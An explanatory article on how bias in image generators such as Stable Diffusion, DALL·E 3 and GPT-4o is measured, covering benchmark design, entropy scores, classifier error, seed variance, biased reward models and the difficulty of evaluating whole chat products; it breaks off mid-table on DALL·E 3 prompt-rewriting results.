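# Bias benchmarks for generative models and how far they apply to real-world use

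## How is bias in an image generator measured?

An image generator is a program that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Examples are Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, and the image tool in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Prompts usually leave out many details. "A photo of a doctor" doesn't specify gender, skin tone or age, but the picture has to show all three, so the generator fills them in with whatever its training made likely. Researchers call such a request an under-specified prompt, and since 2022 they have used these prompts to test whether generators favour some social groups over others. A bias benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed scoring rule, which lets testers compare generators.

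The simplest test uses one prompt. A tester enters "a photo of a doctor" a hundred times, for example, labels each person in the results as a man or a woman by appearance, and counts them. The count means little without a target to compare it with, such as the share of women among practising doctors. A Bloomberg study found women in 7% of one generator's pictures of doctors, while women make up 39% of doctors in the United States, according to a second-hand account in Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it*.

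### Five choices behind every score

To build a bias benchmark for an image generator, researchers have to choose the prompts, the number of images, the labels, the statistic that summarizes the labels, and the target. Published benchmarks differ on all five.

Most prompts name a job. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers, of which 32 dealt with gender, and 23 of those looked at occupations. Only 6 considered anyone outside the categories of man and woman. The prompt sets otherwise have little in common. *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs* (Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü, 2025) ran all its comparisons on the single prompt "The face of a nurse", while *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 47,040 prompts.

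The number of images per prompt varies almost as much, from 8 in BiasIG to 500 for each wording of each occupation in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023). With 8 images, one more or one fewer image of a group changes that group's share for the prompt by 12.5 percentage points, so chance alone can shift a result.

Researchers then have to label the people in the images. Human raters can do this, but for thousands of pictures researchers mostly use an attribute classifier, a program that labels the apparent gender, race, skin tone or age of a person in an image. In *DALL-Eval*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether the person looks male or female. For skin tone, they located the face, allowed for the lighting and matched the colour to the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale. Researchers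 also choose which categories to use. Luo and colleagues sort people into four races, while OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document for a new image tool, uses seven. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, decline to read race from a face and measure only skin tone. All these labels describe how an invented figure looks, and classifiers make mistakes.

### From labels to a number

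The simplest statistic is the representation share, the fraction of depicted people who are labeled as members of a given group. If 30 of 100 depicted engineers are labeled as women, women have a share of 0.30. When there are only two groups, one share determines the other. But seven racial groups and hundreds of prompts produce too many shares to compare easily, so many benchmarks summarize them in fewer numbers.

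The entropy score is a common way to do it. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how evenly outcomes spread over the possible categories. Bochernitsan and colleagues use this form:

entropy score = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ) ÷ log₂ n

Here n is the number of groups and each p is one group's share. An empty group adds nothing to the entropy. The divisor, log₂ n, is the maximum entropy for n groups, so the score runs from 0 (everyone in one group) to 1 (all groups equally common). For the engineers, shares of 0.30 and 0.70 give an entropy of 0.52 + 0.36 = 0.88, and since log₂ 2 is 1, the score is also 0.88. Four racial groups at 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% have an entropy of 1.36, and dividing by log₂ 4, which is 2, gives a score of 0.68.

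A score of 0.88 means more than two men for every woman, even though it looks close to perfect. The score also doesn't show which gender is overrepresented, since 70 women and 30 men would get 0.88 as well.

The frequency of mixed outputs is a cruder statistic that counts prompts instead of people. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times and recorded how many prompts produced more than one value of an attribute. If 4 out of 10 prompts do, the frequency is 40%. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on its own generator, describes the opposite case, a "prompt with homogeneous outputs", whose pictures all fall into one category. Because one differing picture is enough to make a prompt mixed, a prompt that returns one woman among 20 engineers counts as much as one that returns ten, and running each prompt more times can raise the frequency but never lower it.

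The score also depends heavily on whether the tester pools the pictures before scoring them. If a generator makes every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, pooling the pictures from the two prompts gives an even split and a perfect entropy score of 1. *FairRAG* (2024), a paper on making generated people more varied, instead scores each prompt separately and averages the results, which would give the same generator a 0. Google's team wanted to avoid accidentally rewarding a biased model in this way when a test set has as many "feminine" as "masculine" prompts.

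A gender split pooled across prompts can hide how little the results vary within each prompt. OpenAI reports that DALL·E 3, its earlier image generator, produced 86% men and 14% women for prompts about single individuals. That pooled split has an entropy score of 0.58, but OpenAI lists 0.17. Averaging the scores of individual prompts would explain the difference, and it fits with OpenAI's finding that only 35% of prompts ever produced both genders in 20 tries. Most prompts produced only one gender, so the 14% does not mean that one in every seven doctors, one in every seven pilots and so on was a woman.

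### One count, three verdicts

Whether the generator that shows 30 women among 100 engineers is biased depends on the target it is compared with. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds three families of target in use.

Under equal shares, or demographic parity, half the engineers pictured should be women, whatever their share of the real workforce. The generator misses this target by 20 percentage points, so it fails.

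Under proportional representation, the pictures should match a real population, usually as a census or labour survey records it. The result therefore depends on which population the tester picks. If 30% of the engineers a generator shows are women, it exactly matches a country where women hold 30% of engineering jobs, but it shows twice the real share for a country where they hold 15%. Nizam and Davis measure the distance from the target with the alignment error, which is the sum of the squared gaps between each group's observed and target share. A lower error means a closer match. For this generator, the error is 0.08 against equal shares, 0 against the 30% workforce and 0.045 against the 15% one.

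The remaining target, performance parity, is equal image quality across groups. A tester would request "a female engineer" and "a male engineer" a hundred times each and count the images that are sharp and match the request. If 95 of the images of men pass but only 80 of the images of women do, the generator fails, even if it produces equal numbers of men and women when the prompt doesn't specify the engineer's gender.

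Smith and colleagues found that researchers seldom justify the target they use or state how close to it a model must come. One argument for equal shares is that a profession should not be tied to a gender or skin tone. Cho and colleagues chose professions they thought met this standard, and the Google team wanted pictures to reflect that anyone can be a doctor or a nurse. But equal shares ignore base rates and depend on how the tester divides people into groups. Each group should get 25% if there are four racial groups, but about 14% if there are seven. A population target is based on data, but somebody must choose the population, and matching today's workforce also reproduces the effects of whatever kept people out of it. Luo and colleagues use world population figures for general prompts and US labour statistics for jobs, and they describe both as practical proxies rather than universal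 standards.

Nizam and Davis let the user declare a target and then measure how far the generated images are from it. This seems the most honest approach, though they acknowledge that it leaves open which target to declare. Reporting an entropy score sets a target of equal shares without declaring it, because only equal shares can score 1. OpenAI writes that its data imply no single correct balance of gender or race, but in the same document it names higher entropy as a key measure of progress.

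### Three kinds of bias

Counting the people in generated images detects representation bias, in which the outputs favour some groups over others. But it can entirely miss stereotyping, which links a group to roles, traits or surroundings that the prompt never mentioned. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) reports that Stable Diffusion produced a shiny, new car when asked for an American man with his car, but a car in bad condition when the man was Ethiopian. Each picture contains the man in the prompt, so a tally of nationalities would show no bias.

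Amplification is a matter of comparison: the generator exaggerates a skew that already exists somewhere else. Seshadri and colleagues compare generated pictures with the training pictures and compute, for each occupation,

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. For engineers in Stable Diffusion they found 10% women against 25% in training, so the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. A generator with 30% women and the same training data would score −5, meaning that it softened the skew, and it would still fail the equal-shares target.

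Even the 15-point amplification is open to dispute. Captions in the training data often state gender when it is unexpected, while the test prompts never state it. For example, 68% of the female mechanics had a caption that gave their gender, compared with 30% of the male ones. When Seshadri and colleagues kept only the engineer pictures whose captions left gender out, women made up 10% of them, the same share as in the generated pictures. Across 62 occupations, the average amplification fell from 12.6 points to 4.4 when they chose training captions that resembled the prompts and had no gender words, so most of the apparent amplification came from differences between the captions and the prompts.

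Bianchi and colleagues measure amplification by comparing generated images with the real workforce rather than with the training data. By their measure, 99% of generated software developers were white, while 56% of software developers in the United States identified as white. A model could match its training images exactly and still amplify bias in this sense, if those images, taken from the web, were already more skewed than the profession.

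### The model and the system around it

All of these measures apply most cleanly to a model, the trained network that turns a prompt into an image, but the public mostly uses a whole product, or system. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the model as one component of ChatGPT, and the process has gained more steps since then. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a language model first checks the request against company policy and may refuse it. If the request goes through, a second model, the monitor, checks the text and any uploaded pictures before they reach the image tool. The image model then makes the picture, and the user sees it only if it passes another check by the monitor. The system may also change the prompt. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and add detail to a basic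 request before the final image appears. Someone who types "a doctor" may therefore get a picture based on much more than those two words, or no picture. Counting the doctors in ChatGPT's pictures measures the output of this whole system. The card for Images 2.5 reports test results for violence, hate and self-harm, among others, but gives no figures on the gender, race or skin tone of the people in the pictures.

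### From DALL-Eval to BiasIG

Much later work followed the pattern of DALL-Eval (2022). It combined 83 professions with "a man", "a woman" and "a person", added three prompts without a job for a total of 252 prompts, and made 9 images for each. It measured bias as the average distance between each group's share of the images and an equal share, which for two genders runs from 0 to 0.5. (The engineer images with 30% women would score 0.20.) Stable Diffusion scored 0.36 and minDALL-E, another publicly released model, scored 0.20. For "a person who works as an engineer", Stable Diffusion produced only men, while minDALL-E's result corresponds to eight men and one woman. Gender varied with occupation, but skin tones clustered around the fifth and sixth of the ten steps of the Monk scale whatever the job.

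In the same year, Bianchi and colleagues compared generated images of ten occupations with US labour statistics, using 100 images per occupation and prompts that began "A photo of the face of". Women are a slight majority of American flight attendants but made up 100% of the generated ones. Much of the paper consists of striking single examples, which the team chose because they expected pictures to alert people better than rates would, so it is a strong warning but is poorly suited to ranking models.

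BiasIG is a current and much larger benchmark. Its prompts cover 179 occupations, 11 sets of social relations such as husband and wife, and 12 pairs of opposite traits such as rich and poor. Some prompts specify sex, race or age ("a male nurse"), while others leave them open. To label the images, Luo and colleagues trained a vision-language model on about 195,000 photographs of faces. The model agreed with human annotators 97.9% of the time on a check set of 1,000 generated images.

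One of the benchmark's three scores, the explicit score, is the fraction of images that show the sex, race or age in the prompt. Another, the implicit score, covers the open prompts. It is the cosine similarity between the generated and reference shares of each group, rescaled to a maximum of 100. The eight models had implicit scores between 82 and 89, but scores in this range do not rule out strong bias, because a generator that drew only men would still score 85 against an even split of men and women.

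The last score, the manifestation factor, addresses the contrast that DALL-Eval found between gender and skin tone. It starts at 0.5 and compares a model's outputs for the two halves of a pair such as "rich" and "poor". If the model over-produces white people for both, the factor falls towards 0, which Luo and colleagues call ignorance. If it over-produces them for "rich" and under-produces them for "poor", the factor rises towards 1, which they call discrimination. All eight models scored between 0.62 and 0.66. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models learned stereotyped associations, and that the bias is not just a result of training on too few pictures of some groups. That is plausible, but the factor measures only outputs, so it cannot show what in the training data produced them.

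BiasIG covers eight downloadable models from 2022 to 2024 and has no scores for ChatGPT or Gemini. Newer models are still skewed. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, on emergency scenes with no demographic details in the prompt. Most of the people shown in crisis were men, as were most of the nearest bystanders. The overall bias score, where higher means more skewed, ranged from 17.55 for the Gemini model to 37.12 for Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512.

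## How much of a bias score comes from the way it is measured?

Two generators' bias scores can differ because of the pictures they produce, the program that labelled those pictures, the random numbers behind each picture, or the formula that turned the labels into a score. Researchers have measured most of these effects separately and found that the effects differ greatly in size. Labelling errors are usually small compared with the skews that studies report, but the choice of formula can make the same set of pictures look fairly varied or almost uniform.

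### What labelling errors do to a share

Suppose 10 of 100 generated engineers look like women, and an attribute classifier correctly labels 95% of the women and 90% of the men. On average, it labels 9.5 of the 10 women and 9 of the 90 men as women, so the measured share of women is 18.5% instead of 10%. When one group is much larger, mistakes about its members outnumber mistakes about everyone else, so a very skewed generator tends to look fairer than it is.

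In general,

measured share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the true share of women, a is the fraction of women that the classifier labels correctly, and b is the fraction of men that it mislabels as women. A tester who knows a and b from a check against human labels can work backwards:

p = (measured share − b) ÷ (a − b)

For the engineers, this gives (0.185 − 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.10.

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) builds this correction into a method called CLEAM and tests it on hand-labelled pictures. Some came from StyleGAN2, an older generator that produces faces without a prompt. According to the human labels, 64.2% of its faces were women. A classifier with about 97% accuracy labelled 61.0% as women. It recognized 94.7% of the women and mislabelled 1.7% of the men as women, so the corrected share is (0.610 − 0.017) ÷ (0.947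 − 0.017) = 0.638. A weaker classifier, with 86% accuracy, put the share at 53.2%, close to an even split. The correction raised that to 63.6%.

Teo and colleagues point out that the 97% classifier's error, 5% of the true share, is larger than the improvements reported in earlier papers on reducing bias, which ranged from 0.32% to 2.35%. Some of that progress may therefore have been measurement error. In the same study, the wording of the prompt mattered far more than the classifier. Stable Diffusion drew women in 18.6% of pictures for "A photo with the face of an individual" and in 54.8% when the prompt ended with "a person" instead. Labelling errors moved the first figure only to 20.3%.

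Those results are three years old, and the best classifiers now do well on generated faces. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three classifiers on pictures whose prompts specified everyone's race and gender. FairFace and CLIP were right about race 95–96% of the time and about gender more than 99% of the time, compared with 88% and 93% for DeepFace. Accuracy may be lower on pictures from under-specified prompts, because prompts like "a group of three Black women" probably produce faces that are easier to classify.

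Errors of this size can't explain the largest skews. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people pictured as men. If the true split were even, DeepFace would have had to label more than half of the women as men, yet it agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 sampled images. If it mislabelled 7% of each gender, the formula above puts the true share of men at about 81%, so the errors would make the skew look smaller than it is.

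*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) makes a similar argument about race, using the total variation distance, which is the smallest fraction of people who would have to change groups for the pictures to match a reference population. It ranged from 0.23 to 0.81 across eight models. Labelling errors could produce even the lowest of these figures only if the classifier put 23% of people in the wrong group and all the mistakes skewed the results in the same direction.

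Uneven errors matter more when a tester compares groups. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) found that the accuracy of gender classifiers on Stable Diffusion faces varies with race as well as gender. Suppose women make up half of the people pictured in each of two racial groups, and the classifier correctly identifies all the men, 99% of the women in one group, and 85% of the women in the other. The tester would measure the shares of women as 49.5% and 42.5% and report a seven-point gap that doesn't exist. A single overall accuracy figure would not show that the classifier's errors differ between the groups.

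### What a label can mean

The correction treats human labels as the truth. Researchers could ask people in real photographs how they identify, but a generated engineer has no identity to ask about. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes that this removes one harm, since there is no real person to misgender, and leaves only aspects such as perceived gender to measure. A finding of "70% men" therefore means that viewers would probably see a man in 70% of the pictures. That is still worth knowing, because stereotyped pictures would affect the people who view them. But a two-way label forces every ambiguous figure into one of the two categories. Some researchers avoid labelling individual images directly by building reference clusters of pictures for different genders and checking which cluster each new picture most resembles.

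Perceived race is harder to determine. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort people into five categories and compared its answers with those of two team members on 300 images. The two team members disagreed often enough that the paper concludes a perfect racial classifier is impossible. This also limits the correction formula, because the error rates it uses depend on whose labels the tester counts as correct.

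### Running the same prompt again

An image generator starts each picture from random noise determined by a number called the seed. Changing the seed changes the picture, and may change the gender of the person shown. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report unusually detailed figures on how much the seed matters.

Their benchmark, from September 2026, has 1,831 scenes, with three prompts for each. For example, "A mover helping with relocation" leaves gender open, while the other two prompts for that scene specify a man or a woman. The open prompt tests what the model draws by default, and the other two test whether it follows requests that match or contradict the stereotype. The stereotypes come from two older collections of sentence pairs, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and cover 11 types of bias, including race, religion and age. The team generated three pictures per prompt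 and used a vision-language model to classify each one as showing the stereotyped attribute, its opposite or neither.

With open prompts, the downloadable model Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of pictures and the opposite in 5%. In scenes where all three open-prompt pictures showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of explicit requests for the stereotype but only 54% of explicit requests for the opposite. When asked for a woman mover, it still drew a man in every sampled picture. Stable Diffusion 3 had the same problem.

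The 52% is not an estimate for ordinary prompts, because Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 candidate scenes and kept only those in which Qwen-Image's open-prompt pictures leaned towards the stereotype. The score used for this selection is noisy, so some scenes get in by luck. To test for this, the team generated new pictures for a sample of scenes, using three new seeds. The fraction that leaned towards the stereotype fell from 86.6% to 61.2% among the kept scenes but was only 8.7% among the rejected ones, so most of the lean found by the selection was real.

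For a single scene, the lean measured with one seed correlates at 0.62 with the lean measured with another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging over three seeds raises the reliability to 0.83. This figure comes from the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how much averaging steadies a score:

reliability of k seeds = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.62 and k = 3, the formula gives 1.86 ÷ 2.24 = 0.83. A tester would need six seeds to get above 0.9.

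These figures describe individual scenes, and the total over the whole benchmark varies less between seeds. One judge rated 67.7%, 73.4% and 73.6% of the selected scenes as leaning towards the stereotype on the three original seeds. A few pictures per prompt can therefore be enough to support a claim about a model's average, but not about how it depicts movers, which would take many pictures of them. Larger samples still leave some doubt about single jobs. *Newer Is Not Fairer* gives a margin of 9.8 percentage points either side of an even split for each combination of job and model, and 16 of its 80 combinations fell within that margin.

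Changing the judge had a bigger effect on the headline number. Dai and colleagues had two judges, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4, label the same pictures, and they agreed on 77% of them. They chose opposite attributes for only 0.8% of pictures. Most of their disagreements were about whether a picture showed either attribute, and GPT-5.4 answered "neither" far more often. The default rate was 52% by Qwen3-VL's labels and 37% by GPT-5.4's, which put the rate for the opposite attribute at 3.5%. The direction of the bias is the same with both judges, but either rate should be quoted with the name of the judge.

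Human raters sometimes saw stereotyping that a model did not detect. One open prompt described a person driving a golf cart to help someone at a resort. Twelve people rated the resulting picture 4.25 out of 5 for racial stereotyping, on average, but Qwen3-VL rated it 0.

### What OpenAI's pooled shares hide

Seeds and judges change the labels that go into a score, but the formula matters even when the labels stay the same. OpenAI's March 2025 tables for DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o's image generator show this. DALL·E 3's low entropy score suggests that some prompts nearly always give one gender, which its gender split pooled across prompts doesn't show.

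The mixed-output figures allow another check. If every prompt had an 86% chance of producing a man each time, the chance of getting 20 men in a row would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. About 95% of prompts should then have produced both genders in 20 tries, but only 35% did.

The table below repeats the calculation for both generators and for race. The "expected" columns show what would happen if every prompt followed the pooled shares.

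| Single-person prompts | Largest group | Expected entropy | Reported entropy | Expected mixed prompts | Reported mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, DALL·E 3 | 86% men | 0.58 | 0.17 | 95% | 35% |
| Gender, GPT-4o | 79% men | 0.74 | 0.27 | 99% | 46% |
| Race, DALL·E 3 | 90% white | 0.21 | 0.13 | 88% | 52% |
| Race, GPT-4o | 67% white | 0.53 | 0.36 | over 99% | 85% |

GPT-4o did better than DALL·E 3 on every measure, but its improvement on gender was modest. More than half of its prompts still produced only men or only women in 20 tries. If the reported entropy is an average over prompts, then the prompts that produced both men and women averaged about 0.59 (0.27 ÷ 0.46), which is roughly the entropy of a group with 17 people of one gender and 3 of the other. A user who asks for one picture of a doctor would rarely notice the difference between the two models.

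The racial change is larger. The share of Black people rose from 0% to 19%, and the share of white people fell from 90% to 67%. But the share of Southeast Asian people stayed at 0%, to the nearest percent, and the share of Indian people reached only 2%. The mixed-output figure of 85% can't show these differences because it doesn't measure which groups appear.

For prompts about groups, such as three construction workers, GPT-4o produced 56% men and 44% women, with an entropy score of 0.95. Calculating the score from the pooled shares would give 0.99, so pooling makes very little difference here. One likely reason is that a single picture of several people can include both men and women.

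Labelling errors also affect the mixed-output figure much more than a share. Suppose all 20 people generated for a prompt are white and the classifier gets race wrong 5% of the time. The chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so the prompt will probably count as racially mixed. With a 1% error rate, the chance is still 18%. OpenAI's discussion of bias gives no error rates for its labels, so it is hard to tell how much of the reported variety is real. The entropy score is less sensitive to these errors, since one wrong label in 20 raises it only a little.

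### Scorers that prefer some people

Some tests grade image quality, or how well a picture fits its prompt. Checking whether a generator draws female and male engineers equally well requires grading a great many pictures, so testers usually use an automatic scorer. Some scorers compare the picture with the text of the prompt. Others, known as reward models, learn from people's choices between pictures. Developers also use reward models to train generators and to pick the best of several outputs, so a bias in a reward model can affect the pictures as well as the test results.

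*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether scorers rate a typical-looking picture above a correct one. One of its prompts asks for an uneducated person in a study with exactly one closed book on the desk. The scorer is given two pictures, one that gets the book right but shows a person who doesn't fit the stereotype, and one that fits the stereotype but gets the book wrong. It passes if it gives the correct picture the higher score.

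On 300 such pairs about people, the majority of human annotators chose the correct picture 86% of the time. CLIPScore, a widely used measure of how well a picture fits a text, did so 28% of the time, and the reward model PickScore did so 34% of the time. VQAScore, which asks a model whether the picture shows what the text describes, reached 47%. GPT-5, instructed to judge only correctness, reached 51%, about the same as guessing.

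CLIPScore did even worse on pairs of animals (25%), so the problem seems to be a general preference for whatever looks familiar, including social stereotypes. Roy and colleagues also built the pairs so that the more typical picture was the wrong one, a direct conflict that is rare in ordinary benchmark pictures. Their pairs about people vary religion, nationality and sexual orientation rather than gender or race. Dai and colleagues found that nationality and sexual orientation are among the attributes that generators and judges handle worst. The failure rates therefore don't apply to a gender benchmark, although the same weakness probably affects it.

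In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave scorers closely matched pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender, along with prompts that named a job. The scorers rated men's faces higher for jobs that mostly men do and women's faces higher for jobs that mostly women do, in line with US labour statistics. They also rated men higher for a substantial number of jobs in which women are the majority, but did not rate women higher for jobs in which men are the majority. A test of equal image quality that uses such a scorer could make a generator appear to draw female engineers worse than male ones when the pictures are equally good.

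The team then used the scorers to improve pictures. They started from noise that produced a person of a known race, kept the prompt neutral ("a photo of a doctor"), and adjusted the noise step by step to raise the score. Of the people who did not look white at the start, 89.2% looked white at the end with the reward model HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. When the researchers lowered the score instead, most of these people still did not look white at the end, which suggests that the scorers, not the procedure, caused the shift. PickScore instead raised the share of pictures that a filter flagged as not safe for work, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

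Abdel Magid and colleagues also used CLIP to label race, so the labels share the weaknesses of one of the scorers under test. Labelling error alone is still unlikely to explain a shift of 89%. The experiment used small, fast generators, and the size of the effect may differ in other models.

### Can a crude score still rank models?

More seeds and better classifiers would fix some of these problems, but even a consistent score can measure the wrong thing. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish reliability, whether similar inputs give similar results, from validity, whether the score captures what it is supposed to capture. In one of their examples, American hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs but used software that predicted costs, which are easy to record. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of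 other patients with the same level of need. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

Knowing whether a bias measure is unreliable or invalid helps a researcher decide what to fix. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) suggests that an unreliable measure may be based on a sound idea and need only a better implementation, while an invalid one may still be a good measure of something else. For example, a count of men and women is a good measure of representation, but adding more seeds would not make it detect stereotypes in a person's surroundings.

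Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that researchers should define a concept before they score it. They describe four levels. For GPT-4o's gender score, the first is the broad idea of bias, with all its competing meanings. The second is an explicit definition, such as "men and women appear equally often for every job when the prompt leaves gender open". The third is the set of instruments, here the classifier and the entropy formula. The fourth is the measurement itself, 0.27. Researchers who go straight from the first level to the third still choose a definition, but they leave it implicit in technical details that people outside the field can't easily challenge. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that many disputes about fairness formulas look mathematical but are really about values.

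OpenAI's own tests show why unbiased output has to be defined before it is measured. In these tests, more variety is an improvement for "a doctor", but any variety is an error for "the founding fathers". On prompts of the second kind, GPT-4o matched the expected attributes 97% of the time, against 92% for DALL·E 3. The definition behind both tests must be something like "varied, unless the subject was historically uniform", and someone has to decide which prompts fall under the exception.

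An inaccurate measure can still show a developer which of two generators is less skewed, if it is wrong in the same way for both. In the error formula, the measured share of women rises whenever the true share does, as long as the classifier labels women as women more often than it labels men as women. Dai and colleagues also have some evidence for this. A third judge, InternVL3, gave scores about half as high as Qwen3-VL's but ranked four generators in the same order, except that it swapped the bottom two. With only four generators, however, a random order would match at least that closely one time in six.

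But a classifier that ranks generators correctly by their share of women can still misrank them by how close they are to an even split. The 86% classifier from 2023 recognized 80.1% of women and mislabelled 8.1% of men as women. With those error rates, a generator with 45% women would measure at 40.5%, and one with 57% women at 49.1%. The second would appear much closer to an even split, although the first is actually closer.

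Small improvements in a bias score can also depend on which model does the rating. Dai and colleagues rewrote prompts to counter their stereotypes and graded the new pictures on a 100-point scale that combines low bias with fit to the original prompt. Rewriting raised the score by 6.1 points when Qwen3-VL rated the bias. When InternVL3 rated the same pictures, the score fell by 1.9 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Qwen3-VL had also written the new prompts, so it was partly rating the results of its own rewriting.

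A crude score is therefore good enough to separate models when the gap is large, the attribute is easy to see, and every model gets the same prompts and the same judge. It is much weaker evidence that a model has improved by a few points. Wallach and colleagues add that a measure valid in one context may not be valid in another, so researchers have to check it again in each new context. Moving from a downloadable model to a product like ChatGPT is a change of context.

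## Why is a whole product harder to evaluate than a model?

A bias benchmark for a downloadable image model sends its prompts directly to that model. In a chat product, other programs process the request first, and each can add details about the people to be shown. Testers usually see only their prompt and the finished picture, so they can't tell whether a skewed result comes from the image model, the programs around it, or both.

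### One request, step by step

When a user types "a doctor" into a chat-based generator, the request first reaches a chat model, which follows standing instructions from the company, called a system prompt, and may also consider earlier messages. If the user has spent ten minutes discussing a hospital in Lagos, the doctor will probably be Black.

The chat model then usually writes a new prompt for the image model, a step called prompt rewriting. "A doctor" might become "a middle-aged woman with brown skin, working as a doctor in a bright clinic", or a longer description that still leaves gender and race open. Even a description that leaves them open can affect who appears, because details such as a surgical mask or a village clinic are associated with particular genders or races in the training pictures. OpenAI's thinking mode can also add details from web searches here.

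Next, the image model converts the prompt into numbers that guide the drawing. Some recent models use a language model for this, with its own system prompt. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical*, turned these numbers back into text and often found gendered words, even when the original prompts were neutral, like "A botanist". The demographic attributes in the decoded text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time. This suggests that some of the bias arises before the drawing starts. However, the paper doesn't give the match rate expected by chance, which could be high if the text and the pictures both lean towards men.

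The image model fills in any details the prompt leaves unspecified, and its defaults depend partly on how the company filtered the training data. OpenAI loosened its filters for sexual images when it trained DALL·E 3, partly because strict filters removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women and made the model less likely to draw them. Finally, an output filter may block the finished picture.

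### Different causes, same count

A simple formula shows why the final pictures can't reveal which component caused a skew:

share of women = w × f + m × (1 − g) + (1 − w − m) × d

Here w is the fraction of requests in which the rewriter specifies a woman, and m the fraction in which it specifies a man. The image model follows those instructions at rates f and g, respectively. When the prompt leaves gender open, it draws women at rate d. An outsider measures only the left side of the equation, and many combinations of the five unknowns give the same result.

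For example, suppose one product's prompt rewriter never adds a gender, and its image model draws 30% women by default. A second product's rewriter specifies a woman in a quarter of requests and a man in another quarter. Its model always follows these instructions but draws only 10% women when no gender is specified, so its overall share of women is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.10, which is also 30%. The two products would get the same score, but switching off the rewriter would leave the share of women at 30% in the first and cut it to 10% in the second.

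Two biases can also cancel out. If the image model draws 20% of doctors as women by default, and the rewriter specifies a woman in 37.5% of requests but never a man, the share of women becomes 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.20, or 50%. The product gets a perfect entropy score for doctors. The same rewriter would make the pictures of nurses more skewed, raising a default of 90% women to about 94%. Anyone who used the image model without the rewriter would still get four male doctors for every female one.

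The rates f and g matter because image models don't always follow the prompt. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) reports that 5% of DALL·E 2's pictures showed the opposite gender to the one in the prompt, and that the prompt "black mail carrier" produced pictures of white people. Dai and colleagues found the same problem in Qwen-Image, so the effect can still be large.

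### DALL·E 2 and "12 times more likely"

In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL·E 2 handled prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". The company applied the change "at the system level" and didn't explain the technique. It reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

This is evidence that people noticed a difference in the product, which a classifier's count can't show. But the size of the difference is unclear without the starting figure. If the claim compares percentages, at most 8.3% of users called the images diverse before the change, because 12 times anything higher would be over 100%. A rise from 1% to 12% would fit, as would one from 8% to 96%. If OpenAI compared odds instead, even a rise from 50% to 92% would fit.

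The announcement also omits the number of users and how many pictures each person saw before answering, which matters because a single portrait can't look diverse the way a set of four can. It doesn't break down the people pictured by race or gender, or report results for prompts where more variety would be a mistake. If OpenAI did not change the model itself, as "system level" suggests, a benchmark run directly on the model would have shown no improvement.

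### Rewriting in DALL·E 3

OpenAI published much more about DALL·E 3 in October 2023. In an early trial, the people in users' pictures were mostly white, young and female. In response, OpenAI tuned the instructions ChatGPT followed when rewriting prompts, so that it would describe more diverse people. The company used the term "grounding" for adding specific details to a prompt for the image model to follow. The system was supposed to do this only when the user had left those details out.

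OpenAI compared six set-ups, each with either tuned or untuned instructions. In some, ChatGPT's prompt went straight to the image model, and in others a second language model rewrote it again. The second model was either GPT-4 or a version of the older GPT-3.5 with extra training.

| Second rewriting model | Untuned instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (deployed) |
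| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5 with extra training | 71.1 | 77.1 |

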